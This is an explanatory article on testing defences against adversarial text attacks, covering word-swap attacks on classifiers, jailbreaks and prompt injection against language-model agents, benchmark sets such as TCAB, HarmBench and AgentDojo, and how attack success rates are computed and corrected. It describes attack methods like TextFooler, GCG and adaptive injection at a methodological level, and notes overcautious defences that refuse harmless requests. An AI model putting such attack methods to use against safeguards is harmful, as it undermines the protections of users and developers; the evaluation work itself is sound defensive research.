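# Using adversarial text examples to evaluate defences against text attacks

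## Adversarial text, defences and the scores used to judge them

An adversarial text example is an input that someone has edited or written so that a language model or text classifier makes a mistake, although a human reader would still judge the text, or the task it sets, as before. A text classifier sorts texts into categories, such as spam and not spam, or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Researchers keep the adversarial examples they find and can use them to test other models, or the same model after its developers have added a defence. The share of stored texts that still work seems to measure the defence's strength, but how well it does so depends on where the texts came from, whether anyone adapted them to the defence, and what the researchers counted.

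### What makes a text adversarial

For classifiers there is a standard definition. Write f for the classifier, x for the original text, y for its correct label and x′ for the edited text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a comparison of defences against word-swapping attacks, call x′ a valid adversarial example when

f(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε.

Sim scores how close two texts are in meaning, from 0 to 1, and ε is the lowest score the tester will accept. Without this condition the task would be trivial, since anyone could change a classifier's output by replacing a positive review with a negative one. In practice, Sim is usually computed with a sentence encoder, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers. The cosine of the angle between the two lists is used as a proxy for similarity in meaning. Li and colleagues set ε at 0.84.

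Two film reviews show how such edits can change a classifier's label even though readers would still see the reviews as negative. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on classifiers, gives a character-level example. A classifier marked "the acting is amateurish" as negative with 63.7% confidence. After an attack changed one letter, to "amateirish", the classifier marked the sentence as positive with 82.1% confidence. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives a word-level example, using the sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The paper's attack, TextFooler, changed the label from negative to positive by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully".

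Asthana and colleagues also report a failure in which another attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". The classifier labelled the text "positive", which was correct for the new text. The replacement satisfied the attack's similarity constraint.

Published versions of the definition differ slightly. Jin and colleagues require the new prediction to differ from the model's earlier prediction, while Li and colleagues require it to differ from the correct label. The two versions are equivalent if the model labelled the original text correctly. A text that the model originally mislabelled meets Li and colleagues' condition without any edit, and the scores depend considerably on whether such texts are counted.

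### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A large language model (LLM) that answers in free text has no single label to flip, so attacks on it have other goals. A jailbreak is a user prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in data that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a jailbreak as the user working against the model's designer, and a prompt injection as an outsider trying to turn the system away from what the user intended.

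Neither kind of attack has to resemble any original text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the reason in *Position*, a paper on why security research has become harder with LLMs. An image's correct label depends on its content, so replacing a cat with a dog doesn't show a flaw in the classifier, and researchers need to limit how far an attacker may change the image. A harmful answer from an LLM is harmful whatever the prompt, so there is no obvious natural limit on the input, and almost any string could be an attack. Some apparent successes are also meaningless, such as getting a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user pasted in.

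"Harmful" has no formal definition either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak test that keeps some of the old structure. The tester starts with a base prompt P, which states the harmful request plainly. The attack transforms P into a new prompt, the model responds, and a judge J marks the response 1 for success or 0 for failure. J may be a person, a simple text-matching rule or another LLM. It replaces the correct label used to test a classifier, and it makes mistakes.

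For prompt injection, success is often easier to establish, because the tester can check whether the agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email) sent the message. The tester also needs to check whether the agent still completes the user's task. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak, whereas the user in an injection test has made a legitimate request. An agent that stops work whenever it reads something suspicious won't follow the injected instruction, but it won't complete the user's request either.

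### From spam filters to agents

By the early 2000s, spammers were disguising messages to get them past text classifiers. Academic research grew quickly about a decade later with images, when researchers showed in 2013 and 2014 that tiny changes to an image's pixels could mislead a neural network. They found these changes using gradients, which indicate how each pixel affects the network's error. Text was harder to attack this way because words, unlike pixel values, can't be adjusted gradually. Early methods misspelled, scrambled or deleted words, often with unnatural results, and by 2018 several groups had programs that replaced words with synonyms instead. TextFooler followed in 2019. Jin and colleagues used it to reduce the accuracy of BERT, then among the strongest language models, from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDb film reviews by changing about 6% of the words. Software toolkits soon packaged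 this and other attacks, so running them took little skill.

Prompt injection got its name in 2022, and jailbreaks spread with the chatbots of the same period. Researchers at first treated both as the same problem as adversarial images. The best-known result was GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient, 2023), which uses gradients to search for a string to append to a harmful request. This takes a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues count 500 steps with 512 queries each to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens, the word fragments that LLMs process. They also observed in 2025 that expert humans, working by trial and error, still routinely beat such automated methods, whereas automated methods had beaten humans at attacking image models. Newer procedures have an LLM propose and revise the attack. By 2026, He and colleagues could run six automated attacks that rewrite an injection based on how the defended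 agent behaves.

### The main families of defence

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples paired with the correct answers. Developers either add attack texts to the training data or, for classifiers, alter the numerical representations of words during training. For LLMs, they train the model on jailbreaks or injections paired with the behaviour they want.

An input filter or detector is a separate component that inspects text before the main model acts on it. Most filters flag or block text, but some clean it. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) built ATINTER, a rewriter that learns to undo adversarial edits and passes the repaired text to an unchanged classifier.

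Prompt-based defences change what surrounds the untrusted text without changing the model. One technique marks the untrusted text with special symbols, and another repeats the user's request after it. Both still rely on the model to follow the right instructions.

Certified defences come with a proof that no edit within a stated set can change the prediction. One method calculates, layer by layer through the network, the range of outputs that the permitted word swaps could produce. Another takes a vote over the predictions for many randomly altered copies of the text. The proof covers only the stated set, and Li and colleagues note that all but one of the certified defences they compared assume the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. Rando and colleagues see little hope of extending this approach to LLMs, where nobody has managed to define a sensible set.

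For agents there are also system-level designs, which fix the plan of action before the agent reads any untrusted data.

### Ways of testing, and what the attacker can see

Suppose a rewriter like ATINTER processes texts before they reach a film-review classifier. The test that needs the least compute uses a fixed attack set: the tester takes texts that fooled the classifier alone, passes them through the rewriter and counts how many still fool the classifier. Any that do are cases of transfer, because the search that produced them targeted the classifier without the rewriter.

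In a re-run attack, the tester runs a standard procedure such as TextFooler, unchanged, against the rewriter and classifier together. The search responds to the defended system, so it can find edits that survive the rewriting. In an adaptive attack, someone who knows how the rewriter works designs or tunes the search against it. Gupta and colleagues re-ran five standard attacks with no limit on queries. They did not try an attack aimed at the rewriter itself, and they advised anyone deploying it to check that possibility.

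The names vary from paper to paper. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls the fixed set "Static Attack Evaluation" and the re-run attack "Targeted Attack Evaluation", and *Robust Text Classification* (Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) uses "static" and "targeted" in the same way. "Targeted" here means only that the search ran against the model under test. Some papers do not state which method they used, and Si and colleagues had to email several authors to find out. The method matters because a defence can do well on a fixed set and badly on the other tests.

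Attackers also differ in what they can see of the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish these levels of access:

- Full access (white-box): the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients.
- Scores only: the attacker can submit any text and receives the model's confidence in each possible label or token. TextFooler works at this level. It deletes each word in turn to see how far the confidence falls, then tries synonyms for the most influential words first.
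- Outputs only: the attacker sees the final label or the generated text and nothing else.

Many authors, including Sourati and colleagues, group the last two together as "black-box". Knowledge of the defence is separate from access to the model. An attacker may know exactly how a filter works and still receive only a refusal from it. Nasr and colleagues follow the custom of computer security and assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power.

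Evaluations should also state the query budget, which is the maximum number of times the attack may query the model. TextFooler used an average of 1,134 queries per IMDb review when attacking BERT. Asthana and colleagues capped every attack at 500 queries per text, while Li and colleagues allowed 50 per word. An attack with the same name is therefore stronger in some studies than in others.

### The scores

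Most scores in this field are fractions, and most of the confusion about them comes from the denominator. The classifier scores below follow Li and colleagues, with the denominator of the attack success rate (ASR) made explicit. The agent scores follow He and colleagues.

| Score | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | unattacked texts the model classifies correctly | all test texts |
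| Accuracy under attack | texts the model still classifies correctly after the attack has tried to change them | all test texts |
| ASR, classifier | texts the attack turns from right to wrong | texts the model first got right |
| ASR, prompt injection | attacked runs in which the agent carries out the injected task | all attacked runs |
| Utility under attack | attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task | all attacked runs |
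| Benign utility | clean runs in which the agent completes the user's task | all clean runs |
| True positive rate of a filter | attack inputs the filter flags | all attack inputs |
| False positive rate of a filter | harmless inputs the filter flags | all harmless inputs |

Suppose a tester has 1,000 texts. The model classifies 900 correctly, so clean accuracy is 90%. After the attack it still classifies 270 correctly, and accuracy under attack is 270/1,000, or 27%. The attack turned 630 right answers into wrong ones, which makes the ASR 630/900, or 70%. The three figures hang together:

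ASR = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ clean accuracy) = 1 − 0.27/0.90 = 0.70.

A defence can improve the ASR just by lowering clean accuracy. Suppose it lowers clean accuracy to 60% and leaves accuracy under attack at 27%. The ASR improves by 15 points, falling to 330/600, or 55%, even though the defended model gets no more attacked texts right than before and many fewer ordinary ones. Reporting the ASR without the clean accuracy can hide this.

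A filter should be judged on both its true positive rate and its false positive rate, because a filter that flags everything has a rate of 100% on both. Agents likewise need both attack success rate (ASR) and utility under attack, because an agent that abandons every task scores zero on both. These two scores need not add up to 100%, since an agent can carry out the injected task and then finish the user's.

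### One outcome, several success rates

The same 1,000 texts can also give two other success rates. A tester who divides the 630 flipped answers by all 1,000 texts reports an ASR of 63%. One who also counts the 100 answers that were already wrong before the attack reports 73%. Both figures, like the earlier 70%, are arithmetically correct.

A written definition of attack success rate (ASR) does not always make clear which texts the denominator includes. Li and colleagues define ASR as successes divided by "all texts attempted". For BERT under TextFooler, they report clean accuracy of 94.5%, accuracy under attack of 19.1% and an ASR of 79.6%. Dividing by the texts BERT originally classified correctly gives 79.8%, and dividing by all texts gives 75.4%, so "attempted" evidently excludes the texts BERT already got wrong. Readers can run this check on any paper that reports both accuracies.

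The same ambiguity affects accuracy figures. Gupta and colleagues report "adversarial accuracy", which they define as 100 minus ASR. In the worked example that would be 30%, against an accuracy under attack of 27%. The gap widens when a model is poor to begin with. One defence in their comparison, SampleShielder, had a clean accuracy of 41.4% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and an adversarial accuracy of 41.7% under an attack called BAE. Attacks do not normally make a classifier more accurate. The likeliest explanation is that the second figure is a share of the texts first classified correctly, in which case accuracy under attack was nearer 17%. (SampleShielder deletes parts of the input at random, so chance could also have moved the figure a little.)

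An agent's attack success rate (ASR) also depends on which test cases are counted. *InjecAgent* (2024), a set of injection tests for agents that use tools, reports ASR-all, which covers every test case, and ASR-valid, which leaves out cases where the agent's output was not valid. If an agent produces valid output in 400 of 1,000 cases and obeys the injection in 100 of those 400, its ASR-all is 10% and its ASR-valid is 25%. ASR-all can therefore make an agent look safe because it often fails to produce valid output. It also helps to know how often the attacker's goal occurs without an attack. *LongPIBench* (2026) includes that baseline. For an older open model summarising emails, it was 2%, compared with 34% to 79% with an injection, depending on how the attacker worded it.

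For jailbreaks, the ASR can be counted per attempt or per request. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, and 50 attempts succeed across 40 of the requests, the ASR is 5% per attempt and 40% per request. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed such counts. It reported an ASR of 0.89 for one method and 0.31 for GCG on Llama 2, a model from 2023. For the first method, a program had picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while for GCG the researchers had generated a single response. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then K independent attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.01 and K = 392 that is 98%, so the comparison could not show that the first method was the better attack.

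The judge adds an error of its own. For a judge, a true positive is a real success that it marks as one, and a false positive is a failure that it marks as a success. If α is the true success rate and each response counts once, the ASR that a tester should expect to observe is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. Chouldechova and colleagues work through two systems that attackers really defeat half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. On one system the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, and the expected ASR is 60%. On the other the rates are 0.76 and 0.16, and it is 46%. The second system looks clearly safer, and the whole difference comes from the judge.

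## Assembling the set of attack texts

To compute any of these scores, a tester needs attack texts, either from an existing collection or from a new search. The main reason to reuse existing texts is to save time. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) report that generating 5,000 examples from IMDb film reviews took up to 44 hours, or about half a minute each. Most of that time is spent querying the victim model, which is the model under attack. Testing a stored example takes one query, whereas against BERT on IMDb, TextFooler averaged 558 queries per review and PWWS, another synonym-swapping attack, averaged 1,681.

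Reusing stored attack texts saves far more queries when the target is an LLM. GCG makes 256,000 queries for each harmful request, or 25.6 million for a set of 100, while replaying the 100 finished prompts takes 100. Storing the texts also lets different teams test on the same set and pay for human checks only once. However, a stored set tests only transfer, meaning whether attacks made against one model also work against the defended one.

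### Building a set for classifiers

TCAB, a collection of attacks on text classifiers, is a useful example because Asthana and colleagues documented each of their design choices. They built it mainly to train and test programs that detect attacks and identify the method behind them, rather than to rank classifiers by robustness. They assembled its 1,504,607 successful attacks and 909,987 clean texts between November 2020 and November 2021.

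TCAB's builders began by picking tasks. Three of its six datasets concern sentiment (tweets about climate change, IMDb reviews and short film-review phrases from SST-2), and three concern abusive comments. People have much more reason to attack an abuse filter than a film-review classifier. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, criticised the field for testing mostly on tasks like sentiment analysis while claiming to reveal security problems. The task also affects how many examples an attack yields. In their experiments, TextFooler succeeded on 10.4% of hateful and offensive tweets and on 0.2% of emails used to test spam filters. Yoo and colleagues had a success rate of 99% with the same attack against BERT on IMDb.

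Asthana and colleagues trained three victim models from 2018 and 2019, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, on each dataset, with accuracies from 79.8% to 96.6%. They used several because the same attack can make quite different edits against different models. Anyone who runs TCAB's texts through a newer classifier is measuring how well attacks on these three transfer to it. A tester who wants to know what a defence adds to a particular classifier should therefore attack that classifier without the defence and add the resulting texts to the set.

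Asthana and colleagues attacked only texts that the victim model had not seen in training and had classified correctly. For the abuse datasets, they also required the text to be toxic, since most attackers want to get abuse past a filter. They mention the reverse case, in which someone tricks another user into posting a harmless text that triggers the filter and gets that user banned, but consider it much rarer. TCAB therefore can't show whether a defence stops such attacks.

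TCAB used twelve attack methods from two public toolkits, with a cap of 500 queries per text. TextBugger appears twice because both toolkits have a version of it. The cap matters most for long texts. IMDb reviews average 231 words, so TextFooler uses about 231 queries to rank the words before it replaces any. It succeeded on 51% of IMDb reviews in TCAB, while Yoo and colleagues reported 99% against BERT. The victim models weren't identical, but the cap probably explains much of the gap, since TextFooler averaged 558 queries in Yoo and colleagues' tests.

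TCAB keeps every successful attack, which makes the mix of methods uneven. The SST-2 part has about 5,500 texts from TextFooler and about 74,100 from DeepWordBug, an attack that introduces typos, even though TextFooler succeeded more often (94% against 79%). Dividing the counts by the success rates gives roughly 6,000 attempts for TextFooler and 94,000 for DeepWordBug. TextFooler would therefore have little effect on an average over all the SST-2 texts. Testers can avoid this by reporting a score for each attack or drawing an equal number of texts from each.

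The last steps are adding clean texts and splitting the collection. TCAB uses 60% of its texts for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and keeps every version of a source text in the same part. With twelve attacks and three victims, one review can appear in up to 36 edited versions as well as the original. A random split could inflate scores, because a detector could learn to recognise the review instead of the edit, and a classifier could memorise the label from one version and apply it to the others. Grouping by source text still leaves all twelve attacks in both the training and test sets, so testing a detector on unfamiliar attacks also requires holding out whole attack methods.

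### Pairing clean and attacked texts

A filter's test set needs clean texts so that the tester can count false alarms. Yoo and colleagues found that researchers rarely explained how they had chosen these texts, and described two ways to choose them.

In their Scenario 1, the tester draws two separate samples from the test data. The tester attacks every text in the first sample that the classifier labels correctly, and keeps the successful attacks as the attack texts. The second sample supplies the clean texts, and the tester can choose its size to set the ratio of attacked to clean texts.

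In Scenario 2, the clean texts and attack texts come from a single sample. The clean texts are the whole sample and the attack texts are the successful attacks on it, so each attack text has its original in the set. The tester no longer controls the ratio between them. A sample of n texts gives n clean texts and n × a × s attack texts, where a is the classifier's accuracy and s is the attack success rate, so there are a × s attack texts for every clean one. For TextFooler against BERT on IMDb, that is 0.919 × 0.99, or about 0.91, which is almost balanced. Yoo and colleagues also used a stricter version of TextFooler that allows only very close paraphrases and succeeded 11% of the time. The formula then gives about one attack text to ten clean ones, and they report a ratio of around one to nine.

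The ratio of attack texts to clean ones can change a detector's score even when the detector behaves the same way. Suppose it flags 99% of attack texts and 10% of clean ones. On 1,000 of each, it raises 990 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so 91% of its alarms are correct. On 111 attack texts and 1,000 clean ones, it raises 110 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so 52% are correct. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, also falls. One detector's F1 on the strict attack was 95.0% in Scenario 1 and 73.7% in Scenario 2, although it caught 98.8% of the attack texts in both.

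Scenario 2 suits a tester who wants to see what an edit does to a given text, since the topic and style stay the same. Scenario 1 allows a balanced set, but a weak attack requires many source texts. At a success rate of 11%, a tester must draw almost 10,000 reviews to get 1,000 attack texts. On SST-2 the strict attack succeeded on only about 80 of 1,700 texts, and Yoo and colleagues left it out of their results for that dataset. Neither scenario reproduces the share of attacks in real traffic, so it is safer to compare detectors by their true and false positive rates, which don't depend on that share.

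### Keeping or discarding failed attacks

TCAB and the main experiments of Yoo and colleagues leave out failed attacks. This makes sense if the set is meant to contain only texts that fool a classifier, but excluding failures loses information.

If a set contains only successful attacks, the attack success rate can't be calculated from the texts alone, because the number of attempts is missing. A thousand successes could have come from 1,050 attempts or from 10,000. The original victim model also scores 0% on such a set, because it got every text wrong. Almost any other model will score higher, with or without a defence, so an improvement from 0% to 40% may have nothing to do with the defence. The fair comparison is with an undefended model that was not a victim, such as the same classifier trained again from a different random start.

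Discarding failures also biases the set towards texts that are easy to attack. On Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, all twelve of TCAB's attacks often succeeded on the same comment, while on IMDb more than three rarely succeeded on the same review. A set made only of earlier successes also leaves out texts that failed against the victim but may still fool the defended model, since a defence can introduce errors of its own.

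Failed attacks are also worth keeping for testing detectors, because many real attackers can't query the victim model and some of their attempts will fail. A company that uses reviews to measure public opinion may want to remove those attempts too, even if its classifier labelled them correctly. When Yoo and colleagues added failed attacks to the test, detection became much worse for the two attacks that failed most often. They also note that some failed attempts are almost identical to the original text, and no detector could be expected to flag those. The simplest solution is to store every attempt with its outcome and query count, so the tester can include or exclude failures depending on the question.

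### A small set with human checks

Automatic attacks often change a text's meaning, and people checked only a sample of TCAB's examples. In *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues took the opposite approach and built a test set of 4,978 examples, about 1/300 the size of TCAB. They started from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests that includes judging sentiment and deciding whether two questions are duplicates.

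They ran automatic attacks on three victim models (BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models) and kept an example only if it also fooled the other two. They then dropped texts in which a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example, and it stayed in the set only if at least four agreed and their label matched the original. About 90% of the automatically generated examples failed one of these tests. The final set also includes 747 examples from earlier human-written collections and templates, which did not go through the same filtering.

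Adversarial GLUE contains finished attack texts, and its main advantage is that nobody has to repeat the human checks. The test portion is secret, which makes it harder to train on the answers. Developers upload a model to an evaluation site and receive its scores.

The transfer requirement makes the set harder than an ordinary sample of attack texts, because it selects for weaknesses that several models share. ELECTRA, a 2020 model that was not one of the victim models, averaged 93.2 on the ordinary GLUE tasks and 41.7 on the adversarial ones. RoBERTa, which is closely related to two of the victim models, averaged 50.2 on the adversarial tasks. These scores are useful for comparing models on the same texts, but they don't measure how often a particular attack would succeed.

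### Generating new texts for each model

A tester can also store the attack procedures and use them to produce new texts for each model. Chen, Gao and colleagues built a toolkit for this called RobTest, described in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (2023). It covers eight kinds of change: typos, look-alike characters, sound-alike spellings, synonyms, words that fit the context, changed word endings, altered sentence structure and irrelevant additions. In their experiments, they took 1,000 texts from each dataset and made at least 100 versions of each text at every level of editing, from light to heavy.

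RobTest reports an average score and a worst-case score. The average is the share of edited versions that the model classifies correctly. The worst-case score is the share of texts for which the model classifies every version correctly. RoBERTa classified 95.3% of unedited SST-2 texts correctly. With the lightest level of random typos, its average score was still 90.1%, but its worst-case score was 35.5%. An attacker who could try 100 versions of each text would therefore succeed on most texts, even though an ordinary user's occasional typo would rarely cause an error.

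The tester can reuse the source texts and the procedures, but has to run the procedures again when a developer adds a defence. This is therefore a re-run attack, and it needs far more queries than replaying a stored set. With 100 versions of each text, testing 1,000 texts takes 100,000 queries for one kind of edit at one level. Two models may also receive different texts, because some of RobTest's procedures use the model's own confidence scores to decide which words to change. The output is a profile of the changes that a classifier handles badly, which is more useful than a single accuracy figure to a developer choosing what to fix.

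### Sets for language models

Test sets for LLMs vary in what they contain. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful requests, 400 with text only and 110 with an image. These are base prompts that an attack method still has to transform. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 such methods against 33 models and defences. A tester can reuse the requests, the attack code and the judge, and generate new attack texts for each defence.

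HarmBench sets aside 100 requests for development and 410 for testing, and forbids tuning an attack or defence on the test requests or on others with the same meaning, which is equivalent to splitting by source text. It also fixes the length of the model's responses at 512 tokens, because this setting alone could change the measured success rate by up to 30%.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) stores finished jailbreak prompts as well as 100 harmful requests. Each record has the prompt, the model's response, the judge's verdict and, for attacks that search, the number of queries. A tester can send the same prompts to a defended model within minutes. Chao and colleagues warn that this gives only a lower bound on the success rate an attacker could reach, since nobody adapted the prompts to the defence.

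The result also depends heavily on which prompts are in the set. One test used a perplexity filter, a defence that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. On Vicuna, an open model from 2023, the filter reduced the success rate of the stored GCG prompts from 80% to 3%, because GCG produces near-gibberish. Another attack combined a readable, hand-written template with a suffix found by random search, and the filter only reduced its success rate from 89% to 88%. A set containing only GCG prompts would therefore have overstated how well the filter works against other attacks.

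JailbreakBench also has 100 clean texts, which are harmless requests matched by topic to the harmful ones. For example, it pairs a request for a fake charity's business plan with a question about businesses that have misused donations. A defence that refuses both has probably learned to react to the topic. These pairs help to catch overcautious defences, though Chao and colleagues call them only a quick check and note that developers may disagree about some borderline cases.

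It's easy to train and test on the same requests by accident, because the collections borrow from one another. Of JailbreakBench's harmful requests, 27% come from HarmBench and a related 2023 competition, so a developer who trains a defence on HarmBench and tests it on JailbreakBench needs to remove the overlap first. HarmBench also offers finished jailbreak strings as well as requests; its team released them in February 2024, shortly after the paper. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) still presents HarmBench as a standard for comparing attacks and defences. Older jailbreak prompts have dated more than the requests. Chao and colleagues found that a popular hand-written template that worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna failed on every request to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they suspected that OpenAI had patched it.

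For agents, the reusable part can be a whole working environment. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built simulated versions of an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools between them. There are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases:

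40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629.

The emails, files and web pages in these environments contain placeholders. The tester supplies an attack function, which takes the attacker's goal and returns the text to put in each placeholder. The agent then carries out the user's task with live tools, and ordinary code checks whether the attacker's goal was met, for example whether money was transferred or a message sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using an LLM as the judge because a successful injection might also take over the judge. InjecAgent, by contrast, gives the model a single prepared tool output and doesn't test whether the agent would have called that tool.

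AgentDojo includes some generic attack templates, but it is not intended as a fixed attack set. The paper argues that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any one known attack, so testers should write new attacks for each defence. The environment doesn't require this, and a tester who runs only the supplied templates is using a fixed attack set, even though the tools are live.

AgentDojo was still in wide use in 2026. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers. AgentDojo has also grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 task pairs, so results should state the version. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on filters that check an agent's actions before the agent carries them out, used AgentDojo alongside a newer set called AgentDyn. AgentDyn has longer and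 more open-ended tasks, and some of its third-party text contains instructions that help with the user's task, so a defence that makes an agent ignore every instruction in its data would do badly on it.

### Two datasets named AdvBench

Two unrelated datasets share the name AdvBench. Chen and colleagues released the first with their 2022 paper. It consists of ten ordinary labelled datasets for five security tasks: detecting misinformation, disinformation, toxic language, spam and sensitive information. Zou and colleagues released the second, a list of harmful requests for testing LLMs, in 2023 along with GCG. In JailbreakBench, 18% of the harmful requests come from this list.

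The first AdvBench supplies source texts for attacks on classifiers, and the second supplies goals for jailbreaks. Neither contains finished attack texts. An "attack success rate on AdvBench" could refer to either, and the quickest way to tell is to check whether the victim is a classifier or a chatbot.

### Matching the set to the test

| Purpose of the test | Kind of set | Example | What the tester can reuse |
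|---|---|---|---|
| Train or test a detector on known attacks | Many finished attack texts with clean texts, split by source text | TCAB; the Yoo and colleagues set | Attack texts, clean texts and records of the attack used |
| Compare classifiers on the same checked texts | Small human-checked set with a secret test portion | Adversarial GLUE | Attack texts and human labels |
| Find which kinds of edit a classifier handles badly | Procedures that generate new texts for each model | RobTest | Source texts and attack code |
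| Compare jailbreak attacks, or defences against them | Harmful requests, with attacks run afresh | HarmBench | Requests, attack code and judge |
| Check quickly whether known jailbreaks still work | Finished jailbreak prompts | JailbreakBench | Prompts and earlier responses |
| See whether a defence refuses too much | Harmless requests matched to harmful ones | JailbreakBench | Both lists of requests |
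| Test an agent's defence against prompt injection | Live environment with placeholders for attack text | AgentDojo | Tasks, tools and success checks |

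## Checking that attack texts are valid and successes are real

A stored attack text is evidence against a classifier only if its original label is still correct, and often it isn't. In a positive film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its answer from positive to negative, as many readers would, but this still counts as a mistake in the attack success rate (ASR). In tests of LLMs, the judge that marks a response as harmful can also be wrong. In both cases, evaluators have to check how many of the recorded successes are real.

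### How often attacks change the meaning

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two synonym-swapping attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. They asked people whether the edits preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid text. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. An automatic grammar checker found more errors after the edits than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. People could tell short film reviews altered by TextFooler from real ones 69% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

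A much harsher estimate comes from Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the successful texts from four attacks on BERT did not preserve meaning. However, nobody rated whole texts. Workers rated 100 word swaps from each attack, highlighted in a short fragment of the text, on a scale from 1 to 7. For TextFooler, 24% of the swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved), and for BAE, 3% did. Hauser and colleagues then counted a text as valid only if every swap in it was valid, and estimated the share of valid texts as

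Σ p(i) × qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of successful texts with i swaps and q is the share of swaps that the workers accepted. If q is 0.24, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two swaps has a 6% chance, and a text with three has about 1%. The totals came to about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent, which Hauser and colleagues admit is not true. They argue that the real share is probably lower, since readers are less likely to accept several odd words together. But bad swaps may cluster in the same texts, which would leave more texts with none. The 96% to 99% figure is therefore a rough extrapolation.

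In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined where the bad swaps come from. The attack PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups them by word sense, but ignores which sense the text uses. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend" under the right sense and "urge" under another. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 swaps PWWS made in news stories and found that only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% came from a different sense. TextFooler instead picks words whose embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) are close to that of the original word. Of the 30 nearest words, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense. These counts recognise only synonyms listed in WordNet, but a word can leave a text's label unchanged without being a listed synonym.

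For TCAB, Asthana and colleagues checked only whether the edited texts kept their original labels. Five workers rated how positive or how toxic each of 5,581 edited texts was, from 1 to 5, without seeing the original. A text counted as keeping its label if its median rating fell on the correct side of 3. In the three sentiment datasets, 48% to 52% of texts kept their labels, compared with about 81% in each of the three abuse datasets.

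### Why the estimates differ so much

| Study | What was judged | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Original and edited passages | Edits preserve the meaning | Averages of 3.28 and 2.70 out of 5 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Single swaps, highlighted | Every swap preserves the meaning | 1% to 4% of texts valid, by extrapolation |
| Chiang and Lee | Single swaps, compared with WordNet | Synonym in the right sense | 20% of PWWS swaps |
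| Asthana and colleagues | Edited text alone | Original label still correct | About 51% of sentiment texts and 81% of abuse texts |

The biggest difference is whether raters judge meaning or label. Calling a film a "motorbike" changes the meaning of a review, but it doesn't turn praise into criticism. The attacks differ too, because TCAB includes some that make typos, which readers can usually correct, while the other three studies looked only at word swaps. What the raters see also matters. Hauser and colleagues highlighted each change because they suspect that people who compare two long texts tend to miss a few changed words.

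The gap between sentiment and abuse within TCAB probably comes from differences in the texts. The sentiment of a short review often depends on one word, and many attacks search for that word. An abusive comment may contain several insults and still be abusive after an attack changes one of them.

A text used to attack a classifier must at least keep its original label, so TCAB's check for this is usually the right one. The check is slightly strict, because it counts a sentiment text with a median rating of exactly 3 as having lost its label, even if readers only found the text unclear.

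### Correcting the attack success rate

Li and colleagues' figure for TextFooler against BERT, an ASR of 79.6%, can show the size of the correction. If only 51% of the successes kept their label, the share of attempts that produced a valid success would be

0.796 × 0.51 = 0.41, or 41%.

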